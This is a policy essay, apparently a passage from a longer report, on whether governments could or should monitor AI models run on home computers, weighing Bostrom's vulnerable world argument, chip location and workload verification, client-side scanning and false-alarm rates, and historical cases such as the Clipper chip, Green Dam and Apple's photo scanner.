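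Barnett accepts that once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it, and he thinks this might be prohibitively difficult. They couldn't rely on the developer to delete the model either, since ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. He therefore wants to stop dangerous models from being trained at all.

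The best open-weight AI model that fits on one gaming card, the RTX 5090, matches the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to a copy of Epoch AI's findings on Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI compared small open-weight models with the leading models of any size on four measures, including difficult science questions and people's votes on which answers they preferred. The practical lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. The card cost under $2,500 when Epoch AI made the comparison and has since become much less affordable.

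Larger open-weight models, which need several machines to run, are closer to the frontier. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity, one of the areas where governments worry most about misuse. An overall score can make open models look closer to the frontier than they are at the tasks that most concern governments. The three-month figure also leaves out models that companies have built but not released.

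Running a model of a given ability is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Some of that fall comes from competition and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes the same researchers' estimate that better algorithms account for a factor of about 3 each year. Better algorithms would let the same home computer do more without an upgrade.

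These lags give governments little time. In 2026 the American government temporarily blocked Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, and allowed its return after the company promised extra safeguards. According to Astral Codex Ten, open-weight models would become as capable as Fable within 6 to 12 months if trends held. Users can remove safeguards from open-weight models, so the same remedy wouldn't work.

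However, the lag depends on companies continuing to give their models away. Recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and according to Astral Codex Ten, companies probably wouldn't give away a model that cost $10 billion. If they stopped releasing models, people would keep the ones they had but could get better ones only by stealing or training them. A government worried about what people might download could therefore deal first with the few companies able to produce those models.

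### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Most people with a dangerous model on their home computer would never use it to cause harm, so the case for monitoring all of them depends on how much damage a very small number could do. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument of this kind.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or various shades of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey because the materials are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make a nuclear bomb. He thinks many cities would have been destroyed, because scientists couldn't have kept the secret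 for long and no government could have confiscated all the glass.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. In his account, the world is vulnerable because states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, countries can't reliably cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

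Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. The threat of punishment doesn't deter them. If the materials are available everywhere, the only general protection left is to catch each of these people before they act.

To show what this could involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI would analyse the recordings and send anything suspicious to human "freedom officers", who could question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global economic output. The authorities wouldn't need to break any encryption, since the tag would record what people typed and what appeared on their screens. For the owner of a local AI model,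 this would go beyond even Level 4, which covers only the contents of the device.

Bostrom doesn't recommend building the system. He considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He warns that despots could use such surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, that a majority could impose its views on everyone else, and that people who felt they were always being recorded might become guarded and bland. Even a system kept on standby would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh these risks, and suggests that it may be prudent to begin with narrower measures, such as closer oversight of biology laboratories.

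Bostrom argues for building the capacity early because a surveillance system would take years to set up, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. But this applies to any imaginable disaster, so on its own it could justify almost unlimited preparation. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously, argues in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that nobody can test it in the usual way, because it is about all possible future technologies. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such dangerous technologies are extremely unlikely to appear, and sees a range of positions in between.

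### Do enough people want a catastrophe?

Critics reply that hardly anyone wants to kill on this scale, and that those who do are often isolated or incompetent. Terrorist groups usually have political aims that mass extinction wouldn't serve. People have also had access to dangerous knowledge for decades without causing a disaster as large as the ones Bostrom describes.

He answers that a small number of attackers can be enough. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let each attacker kill a million people or a billion. Halving the number of would-be attackers helps only if the number each could kill falls within a fairly narrow range, so he guesses that it would reduce this kind of risk by 5 or 10%.

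That works for a weapon as simple as a battery and some glass, but less well for a plan with many difficult steps. If only one in a thousand of those 8,000 people could carry out such a plan, eight would be left, and ordinary police work might find them. AI could weaken this protection by supplying skills that an attacker lacks. The relevant measure is therefore how much more a model on a personal device helps someone who already has the motive than a search engine or textbook would. Benchmark scores for science questions don't measure that directly.

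### Could defences do the job instead?

Another reply is that people can protect themselves against dangerous technology without watching everyone who might use it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay responding to Bostrom, calls such protections antidotes. Antidotes to an engineered disease might include cheap vaccines and better protective equipment. The essay argues that faster progress can even be safer, because it shortens the time between the arrival of a danger and that of its antidote.

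This assumes that nearly every danger has an antidote and that people will find it in time. Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. A single release of a virus can mean having to vaccinate billions of people. Still, even an imperfect defence would weaken the case for surveillance if it made attacks so unlikely to succeed that watching everyone was no longer justified.

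Controls on physical materials can also help. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, thought one way of making a crude bomb was so simple that he refused to describe it. Cities are protected because plutonium is scarce and governments control it. Similarly, instructions from an AI model are less dangerous if the attacker still has to order DNA from a company that checks its customers. Such controls wouldn't stop a cyberattack, which needs no special materials.

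Nielsen also objects that a global surveillance state might itself cause a catastrophe. He notes that the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population, and that governments have come closer than anyone else to causing deaths on the scale Bostrom describes. He is unsure that the benefits of surveillance would ever outweigh the harms, but wonders whether people could design a system with strong enough guarantees to protect liberty as well as safety. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance" and leaves the design for later work.

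### What the case for monitoring individuals needs

Cheaper AI is not enough to justify monitoring people at home. The case also needs all of the following to be true:

- A model that fits on a personal device would let one person, or a small group, cause a catastrophe they couldn't otherwise cause.
- People could get hold of that model despite controls on data centres and on the companies that train and release AI.
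- Defences, controls on materials and ordinary police work would not stop enough of the attacks.
- Monitoring would catch the people who matter. If 8,000 people wanted to destroy civilisation, a system that caught 99.9% of them would still miss eight.
- The harm prevented would be greater than the harm done by the monitoring, including the danger of a government misusing it.

The measured trends support only part of this list. The short lags are good evidence that capable models will keep reaching personal devices for as long as companies release them. They don't show whether such a model would make a catastrophe possible, and everything else depends on that premise.

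The amount of monitoring needed also depends on how the danger arises. If the worry is that people will train dangerous models at home, Level 3 might be enough, because training leaves obvious signs. An RTX 5090 graphics card running at full power for a year would use about 5,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, roughly half what an average American home uses. But someone asking a downloaded model for help with a weapon might use the card for only an afternoon, and nothing short of Level 4 would reveal what they had asked.

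## How would oversight software work, and how reliable could it be?

A government would need oversight software to find a year-long training run or an afternoon's conversation on somebody's own computer. Oversight software is software or firmware that a government requires on a device to report or restrict what the device does. (Firmware is the low-level code that operates a chip or circuit board.) Oversight software could check the device's location, the software it is running, the kind of work it is doing, or the contents of the owner's files and conversations. Engineers have built versions of all these checks, but mostly for data centres or for purposes unrelated to AI, such as blocking stolen phones.

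### Where is the device?

The timed location checks described earlier use servers in known places, called landmarks. Each landmark sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key before replying. According to *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a signal in optical fibre covers at most 200 kilometres per millisecond, about two-thirds of the speed of light. A 10-millisecond round trip over fibre leaves at most five milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. A cautious regulator would use the 1,500 kilometres given earlier, because part of the route might be a radio link, and radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light.

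A quick reply proves that the chip is fairly near, but a slow one proves very little because busy networks and indirect routes also cause delays. Even the 1,000-kilometre circle is nearly six times the size of mainland France, so operators measure from several landmarks and find where the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies this method to rented GPUs and treats any claimed location outside the overlap as false. The landmarks' registered locations also need checking. Of the 169 landmarks that responded, one replied faster than was physically possible from its registered location, which was evidently wrong.

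IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that timing methods are accurate to roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres. GPS is usually accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, and in most cities a phone network can locate a phone to within 50 to 500 metres. IAPS still prefers timing for AI chips because it is harder to falsify. The landmark's operator would learn which chip replied, when it replied and roughly where it was.

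IAPS stresses that its method lets owners prove where their chips are but doesn't let regulators track the chips unilaterally. That distinction would matter little to a laptop owner who was legally required to provide the proof every week.

The method already works on data-centre chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports a successful basic prototype on the H100 and estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips, covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) to use the tool if they are outside the United States.

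Home connections would make the results less precise. If a household's broadband added 15 milliseconds to every reply, each circle's radius would grow by 1,500 kilometres, and a computer next door to the landmark could appear to be in another country.

### What software is it running?

A report about a device is only useful if the authority knows which device sent it and what software produced it. Remote attestation is a cryptographic proof, sent to an outside party, of what software a device is running. It usually works like this:

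1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in a protected part of the chip and records the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. When the device starts, it computes a hash of each important program before running it. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one.
3. An outside server sends a random number, so that it can tell a new answer from an old one.
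4. The chip signs the number and the list of hashes with its secret key.
5. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

The server's operator learns which device answered and exactly which versions of those programs it is running, but nothing about what the owner typed. Attestation also can't show whether an approved program works well. If a monitoring program mistook games for AI training, attestation would still confirm that the approved program was running, without revealing the fault.

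NVIDIA offers attestation for its Hopper and Blackwell chips, which include the H100 and its successors. According to *5G CATS* (2026), the service checks the state of the firmware but not the chip's location. Personal devices also use attestation. Windows 11 requires a security chip that can sign attestation records, and phones let banking apps check that nobody has altered the operating system.

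IAPS gives the simpler example of mobile phones. Every phone sends its network a unique number, and the network can refuse to connect a phone reported stolen. A government could similarly have networks refuse to connect a computer until the computer proved that it was running the required oversight software. People who build their own version of the Linux operating system would fail this check without having done anything wrong, because their software wouldn't match any approved hash.

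Attestation also depends on the chip keeping its key secret. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how well existing AI chips do this against a highly capable government. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by its physical characteristics instead of relying on a stored key. They re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. On a personal device, that fingerprint would be an identifier the owner could never change.

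### What kind of work is it doing?

Training a model and running it, which is called inference, make different demands on a chip. Inference takes only a forward pass, in which data moves through the model in one direction. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, and then an update that makes the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much as running the model on it.

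In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether they could distinguish AI training from other work using ordinary hardware readings. Once a second, they recorded nine measurements that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, without looking at the models or the data. Over about 1,400 runs on nine types of GPU, their classifier was 98.2% accurate. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training.

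Three of the nine were gaming GPUs, including the RTX 5090 and a laptop chip. Rahman and Tajdari included them to test the method on different hardware, and they note that most proposals don't cover consumer devices. The results are still unusually direct evidence that a workload check could work on a home computer. However, their list of non-AI work includes scientific calculations, cryptocurrency mining, rendering and video processing but doesn't mention games, the main reason most people buy these cards.

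A false-alarm rate of 3.06% could also be a nuisance at home. The classifier judged activity in 30-second windows, so at that rate three hours of gaming would produce about 11 false alarms. A regulator could require stronger evidence before flagging anyone, but would then miss more of the training it wanted to find.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured power from outside the chip by clamping a probe around the power cables of one H200, a data-centre GPU. From 930 five-second recordings, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that weren't in their classifier's training data. The update step in training was especially easy to recognise. An auditor who owns the probe doesn't have to trust the computer's own reports, but somebody has to fit the probe and probably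 keep watch over it. In a home, officials would have to open people's computers to fit it.

Software readings avoid the visit, but Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds only if the readings are protected from tampering. The readings would also need signed reports and attestation of the monitoring program. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) notes that current GPUs provide few measurements that an outsider can trust.

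Even a perfect classifier would detect only that someone was training a model, and that person might be a student adapting a small model to summarise lecture notes. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires no approval for a training run below 10^22 FLOP, so enforcing it would also mean measuring how much compute a run uses.

### The guarantee processor

One possible use of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, is to measure the size of a training run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for the British government research agency ARIA, describes the design, which adds a small "guarantee processor" to an AI chip. This processor could read the chip's memory, instructions, network traffic and power use, check them against an agreed rule, and sign a certificate that the owner had complied. The data could stay on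 the machine, so a regulator might learn only that a training run was below the limit.

The guarantee processor could check the work in several ways:

- It could keep detailed logs for an auditor to inspect, which reveals the most.
- It could look for patterns typical of forbidden work, which asks little of the developer but causes false alarms.
- Developers could declare each operation, and the processor could repeat a random sample to see whether the answers matched.
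- The chip could accept work only through approved programming tools, which would make some forbidden tasks impossible to write.

When chips work together, the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the first chip added the 3,000 reported operations to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000, although only 3,000 took place. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that each guarantee processor keep a separate count for every chip that contributed. A list covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

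A secure enclosure would surround the hardware. The simplest version would show inspectors that someone had opened it. Stricter versions would destroy the chip if someone opened them, for example with a voltage surge or a small amount of material that burns at very high temperature.

Authorised parties could also update the rules after installation, and Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring several of them to approve each change, similar to the three signatures in Buterin's plan. They also want outsiders to be able to inspect the design and confirm that it contains no hidden surveillance. These protections are valuable, but they depend on who approves the changes. If the approvers all answered to one government, that government could add a rule nobody expected when the owners bought their hardware.

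FlexHEG isn't ready for data centres, let alone homes. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power, and Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, propose spending about $30 million over three years to produce a mature prototype. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes software-based location checks as feasible soon, but says that building them into hardware with strong protection against tampering still requires research. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEG would replace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers started work. Households would probably take longer, because they have less reason to replace a computer that still works.

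### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The closest real test of restricting one use of a consumer chip began in February 2021. Gaming cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine cryptocurrency, so NVIDIA designed a new card, the RTX 3060, to detect the calculation used to mine Ethereum and cut mining speed by about half. Games ran at full speed, and the system didn't report anyone. NVIDIA soon added the limit to other cards, but miners had defeated it by May 2022.

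NVIDIA had important advantages because it designed the chips, wrote the software that controlled them, and was trying to recognise one well-defined calculation. Software that limited AI would have to recognise many kinds of model while leaving games alone, and games now use AI themselves. NVIDIA's DLSS feature, for example, runs a neural network on the graphics card to produce sharper images and smoother motion.

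Miners, though, could earn money from every unrestricted card, so they had a stronger motive than most AI hobbyists would have. The cards were also physically capable of mining at full speed, whereas Plan A's redesigned consumer chips would lack the hardware to train models efficiently. The mining limit is therefore better evidence against software restrictions than against that proposal.

### What do the files and conversations contain?

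Client-side scanning means checking content on the user's device before it is encrypted or sent. To monitor AI use, scanning software could look for forbidden models or examine users' prompts and the model's answers.

To look for banned models, the software would compute a hash of each large file and check it against a list of those models' hashes. Antivirus programs have long recognised known malicious files this way. False matches would be extremely rare, because the chance of two different files sharing a hash by accident is negligible. The authority might learn only that a listed file was present. However, it would have to maintain a very long list, because hobbyists publish many compressed and adapted versions of popular models, each with its own hash.

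A list can't distinguish a novelist from a criminal, so the software would also have to scan their conversations. It could do this with a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. Here, the classifier would be a small AI model that scores each prompt and answer for signs of danger. Meta has released such classifiers under the name Llama Guard, and the smallest has about one billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone. When the classifier flagged a conversation, the software could block the answer, warn the user or send the conversation to the police. If it only blocked the answer, nobody else would need to know. The technology would be nearly the same in each case, so users' privacy would depend mostly on what the law required the software to do with flagged conversations.

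Context makes these judgements difficult. A nurse, a crime writer and a poisoner might all ask what dose of a drug is fatal. A larger model would probably tell them apart better, but it would have to share the device's memory with the owner's other programs. A classifier with 14 billion parameters would fill most of the memory on a 12 GB gaming card. Owners of cheaper or older machines would have to use a smaller classifier and might face more false alarms. Software that can read every conversation also creates a new security risk on each machine that runs it.

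| Check | What goes in | What an outsider learns | Data-centre chips | Personal devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location by timing | Signed, timed replies | Which chip replied, when, and its rough area | In use | Not built for oversight; phone networks locate phones more precisely |
| Remote attestation | Hashes of running software | Which device it is and what software it runs | In use | In use for security, not AI oversight |
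| Workload readings | Power, temperature, memory use and similar | Whether the device is training a model | Tested by researchers | Tested on three gaming GPUs |
| Guarantee processor | Memory, instructions, network traffic, power | Whether the owner kept a rule | Early prototype | Not built |
| List of models | Hashes of files | Whether a listed model is present | Technique exists | Used against malicious software, not AI models |
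| Content classifier | Prompts and answers | Anything from nothing to the full conversation | AI companies use them | Small classifiers exist |

### Why data-centre designs don't work in homes

Most of these designs assume that inspectors can visit. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that firmware on AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model's parameters. The company would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check whether the copies on a random sample of chips matched those records. Because any chip could be sampled, cheating on any of them would be risky. A household with one graphics card has no larger set to sample from, so the authority would have to inspect that card or rely on what the card reported.

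Avellar and Grunewald suggest another check. An official picks a chip at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship it to somewhere like an embassy. They don't expect this to be much of a burden, since data centres already replace about nine in every 2,000 such chips a year because of faults. A family that sent away its graphics card, though, could have no usable computer until the card came back.

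Because owners have physical control of their devices, ordinary repairs could also trigger a secure enclosure. People open their own computers to clean out dust, add memory or fix a fan, whereas a data centre has guards, cameras and trained staff, and can leave a sealed rack alone for years. If the enclosure destroyed the chip when opened, an innocent repair could cost the owner of an RTX 5090 more than $6,000. An enclosure that only recorded the opening would avoid that loss, but officials would have to decide whether to investigate every repair.

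Connections are less predictable at home as well. IAPS says regulators should be suspicious of a chip that stops reporting its location. This makes sense for an expensive data-centre chip that normally runs day and night, but a laptop usually stops reporting because its owner has closed the lid, gone on holiday or lost the wireless signal. The government could make devices stop working unless they checked in regularly, but this would end the offline use that attracts some people to local AI.

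Older machines are another obstacle. Shavit points out that hundreds of thousands of AI chips sold by 2023 might lack the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find some of them. Far more personal computers have already been sold. A software update could add some checks, but it couldn't add a protected key or a guarantee processor. Scher and Thiergart think technicians could add one version of FlexHEG to existing AI chips, but they would need temporary physical access to each chip.

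The authority would first need to know which machines existed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a design for checking AI clusters, leaves undeclared computers "fully outside of the scope". Finding them is manageable when there are few chips to track. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give an estimate that advanced data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000. They see this small share as a reason to regulate AI chips, because the rules would hardly affect anyone else. Extending the rules to ordinary devices would probably mean tracking far more chips and affecting far more people.

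Shavit accepts that people can misuse small models on their own computers, but says that policing such misuse through hardware would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

### False alarms among 1.5 billion computers

Suppose all these obstacles disappeared and monitoring software ran on 1.5 billion computers. Suppose also that one owner in 100,000 was misusing AI, and that the software caught 95% of those owners while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but they are generous to the software. Its false-alarm rate is about a thirtieth of what Rahman and Tajdari measured for the simpler task of recognising training.

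| | Computers | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misused | 15,000 | 14,250 | 750 |
| Not misused | 1,499,985,000 | About 1,500,000 | About 1,498,485,000 |

The software would produce about 1.5 million false flags and 14,000 true ones, so more than 99% of the people it flagged would be innocent. This happens because innocent people far outnumber guilty ones. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, a hundredth of the rate assumed here. If misuse were ten times rarer, the number of false flags would hardly change, but there would be only about 1,400 true ones.

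The same software would do much better in data centres. If 100 of 10,000 facilities were breaking the rules, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 10. Roughly nine in ten flags would be right, and inspectors could visit all 105 flagged facilities.

The figures for home computers also assume a single check. If the software checked each machine once a week and its mistakes were independent, about 5% of innocent owners, or 76 million people, would be falsely flagged at least once a year. Real mistakes wouldn't be independent, because a crime writer who triggered the software one week would probably trigger it again the next. Fewer than 76 million people would therefore be flagged, but some would come under suspicion repeatedly because of their work or interests.

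Petrie and Aarne recognise that an AI developer who sets off a false alarm may not want to reveal the real work to prove compliance, and suggest that the developer could demonstrate the fault with a harmless example instead. A company with engineers might manage that, but most people couldn't, and would have to either show officials their private conversations or remain under suspicion.

A second test could remove most of the false flags. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, only about 1,500 innocent people would fail both tests, along with 13,500 of the guilty. But if one classifier wrongly flags a question about fatal doses, another probably will too, so the second test would most likely be a person reading the conversation. At ten minutes each, 1.5 million conversations would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 150 people. A government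 could easily afford that, but officials would be reading the private conversations of 1.5 million people who had done nothing wrong.

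## What happened when governments required software on people's devices?

The closest evidence of how AI monitoring might turn out comes from other software that governments wanted people to have. The six most useful cases date from between 1993 and 2026 and concerned phone calls, web browsing, photos, messages and fraud. Some weren't legal requirements. The American government offered its Clipper chip as a voluntary product, and Apple designed its own photo scanner. China, India and Russia ordered manufacturers to install software, but only Russia's order took full effect.

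### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a chip that would encrypt phone calls but let the police decode them. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) explained that encryption protects business secrets and private conversations, but that criminals and terrorists can use it too.

Each device had two secret numbers, or keys, and decoding its calls required both. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two independent bodies would each store one key. To listen to a call, the police would get legal authorisation for a wiretap, normally a court order, show it to both bodies to get the keys, and combine them.

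Nobody had to buy a Clipper device, but the government encouraged sales in other ways. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that American law treated encryption as a weapon, so companies needed a special licence to export it. Clipper products were supposed to avoid that obstacle. AT&T had already announced a device that encrypted phone calls without giving the police access. Officials persuaded the company to switch to Clipper and agreed to buy many of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original version. When asked whether it might restrict stronger encryption by law if Clipper failed, the White House left the question open.

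In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, found that users could keep Clipper's strong encryption while making police access useless. NIST, the government's standards agency, pointed out in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the flaw didn't expose anyone's calls to eavesdroppers, and said that government researchers had known users could defeat the access feature with enough effort. It added that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps would more likely use a different product. NIST meant this as reassurance, but it was also one of the critics' main objections, since a drug dealer had little reason to buy a device that the government had announced it could tap.

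More than 50,000 people signed a petition against the Clipper chip, and Apple, IBM and Microsoft opposed it, according to Discourse Magazine. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with it. Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023) reports that officials declared the chip dead within three years of its announcement.

Historians don't agree on a single reason for Clipper's failure. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive reason was the industry's warning that key escrow would hurt American technology companies' growth abroad. If so, the same concern would apply to AI monitoring, because graphics cards sell worldwide and foreign customers might not want one that reports to the US government. Clipper's failure would also be weaker evidence of how much the public cared about privacy.

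### A weakness that others can use

American and British officials again called for access to encrypted data in the 2010s. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Neumann and 14 other computer scientists and security experts argued that any requirement to provide such access would make everyone less secure.

Good systems now delete each encryption key right after use, so someone who steals a key later can't read old messages. Guaranteed police access would require giving up that protection. It would also add complicated features to a huge number of products, and complicated software has more flaws. These features would be especially hard to test because the police normally use them in secret. Whoever held the keys would also be an attractive target for attackers. Splitting the keys between several holders or keeping them offline would help, but Neumann and his co-authors thought this would be impractical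 because the police demand quick access.

They had real examples of the last problem. Chinese agents had hacked into Google and seen its database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out whom the Americans were watching. Attackers had also stolen many American agencies' sensitive data from the one office that stored it for them.

The article also questions whether the police needed the access. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible. Key escrow was never adopted, yet according to the article the police ended up with better surveillance than before. This is a good reason to distrust such forecasts, though it doesn't show that investigators lose nothing when they can't read a message.

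With AI monitoring, the danger would depend on what an attacker could gain. An attacker who broke into a system of location checks might learn roughly where many computers were, while one who took over the update system for oversight software could change what ran on all of them.

### Green Dam

In 2009 the Chinese government ordered that every PC sold from 1 July include a filtering program called Green Dam, to protect children from harmful material online. Before the deadline, Wolchok, Yao and Halderman (2009) of the University of Michigan examined how the program worked in *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*.

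Green Dam checked website addresses and reportedly blocked images with large areas of skin colour, except close-ups of faces. It also monitored what people typed in other programs. If it found a banned phrase, it closed the program and could report what it found to the authorities. The researchers decrypted its word lists and found political phrases alongside the obscenities, including references to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam* noted that the Chinese government normally blocked political and religious material through its national filtering system, and that Green Dam would extend this blocking to home computers.

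The program also exposed its users to attack. In less than 12 hours of testing, Wolchok and colleagues discovered that any website a user visited could take control of the computer. They also found that the developer, or someone impersonating it, could use updates to install malicious software. The developer quickly released a patch, but the researchers found another flaw that let websites take control in about an hour. They advised people to uninstall the program, although this left some records of the user's activity on the computer.

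The filter made computers less secure, and it was also easy to avoid. Chinese users who tested it together found that it had no effect in the Firefox browser, according to Global Voices, so a teenager could get around it by changing browsers.

American officials complained about Green Dam's effects on trade and the free flow of information, according to Internet News' *U.S. Deplores China's Flawed Green Dam*. Radio Free Asia's *Green Dam Flooded with Problems* attributes the delay of the nationwide launch to bugs and widespread protests. In August 2009 the Chinese government said that home computers wouldn't need the program after all.

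The security flaws came from ordinary programming mistakes, many of which better engineers could have avoided. The flaws are therefore poor evidence that all government-required software must be this insecure. But a legal requirement makes any mistake more harmful, because it puts the same flaw on every new computer and stops buyers from choosing a safer product.

### Apple's photo scanner

Apple had excellent engineers and published its design before launching it. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would look for known images of child sexual abuse. No law required this, but intelligence and police agencies had been lobbying for client-side scanning since 2018, and Apple's system could have reached more than a billion devices. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, describe how it would have worked:

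1. Child protection organisations would supply hashes of known abuse images. Apple would use a hash only if organisations in two different jurisdictions had supplied it.
2. The phone would hash photos bound for Apple's iCloud storage and compare them with the list. These were perceptual hashes, which stay the same when someone resizes or slightly alters a picture, unlike the file hashes described earlier.
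3. Apple would learn of the matches only once a user had about 30 of them.
4. Apple's servers would then check low-resolution copies with a different hash, and an employee would look at them before Apple reported anyone.

People extracted the hash program from existing iPhone software within about two weeks. Less than 48 hours after they published it, others had made innocent images with the same hashes as different images. Apple's later checks would probably have caught most of these fakes, so false matches weren't the worst problem.

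Abelson and colleagues were more worried about the list of image hashes. The phone's owner couldn't inspect it, because the images were illegal to possess and a hash doesn't show what is in a picture. Adding a photo of a protest or a banned religious leader would take the same technical steps as adding an abuse image, and the owner couldn't tell the difference. Someone else would have to stop a government from adding such a photo. Requiring two jurisdictions to submit the same hash would help, but allied governments, such as those of Russia and Belarus, could coordinate. Apple could have refused them, but it had given in to pressure before, when it moved Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company and when it removed a Russian opposition voting app from its store.

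Apple delayed the launch and had abandoned the plan by 7 December 2022, according to a list of earlier posts in Tsai (2025), *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*. Since the scanner never ran, nobody can know whether governments would have misused it or whether Apple would have resisted. *Bugs in our Pockets* shares 11 of its 14 authors with the earlier *Keys Under Doormats*, so the two papers' warnings aren't fully independent.

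One of their technical points applies directly to local AI. If a scanner is part of a single app, determined people can switch to a different app while everyone else stays and gets scanned. People who run AI at home can already choose from many free programs, so a government would soon want to put its scanner in the operating system, where it could potentially see everything on the computer.

### The case for scanning with safeguards

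In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson argue that safeguards can deal with most of these problems. They were then technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, but they say the paper isn't government policy.

Levy and Robinson begin with what scanning achieves. In 2021 the UK's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from the American clearinghouse that collects them from technology companies. It passed 20,038 of them to local police, and these started or contributed to investigations. In the same year, more than 6,500 people were arrested or attended police interviews voluntarily over child abuse offences, and the authorities safeguarded more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson can't say how many of these results came from the companies' reports. Still, many of the reports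 depend on companies being able to see messages, which encryption prevents, and those reports would be lost even if the critics are right about security.

They suggest that child protection charities around the world maintain a single consistent list, to prevent secret changes. Cryptography would let the public confirm that phones were using that list, and auditors would privately confirm that it contained only abuse images. Several people would check each match before it reached the police, to protect anyone who had been sent a fake.

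They accept that offenders may install altered apps that don't report accurately. But scanning can also protect the phone's user. For example, a language model on a child's phone could recognise signs of grooming, warn the child and suggest reporting the conversation. The child has no reason to disable it, and a human moderator sees the messages only if the child decides to report them.

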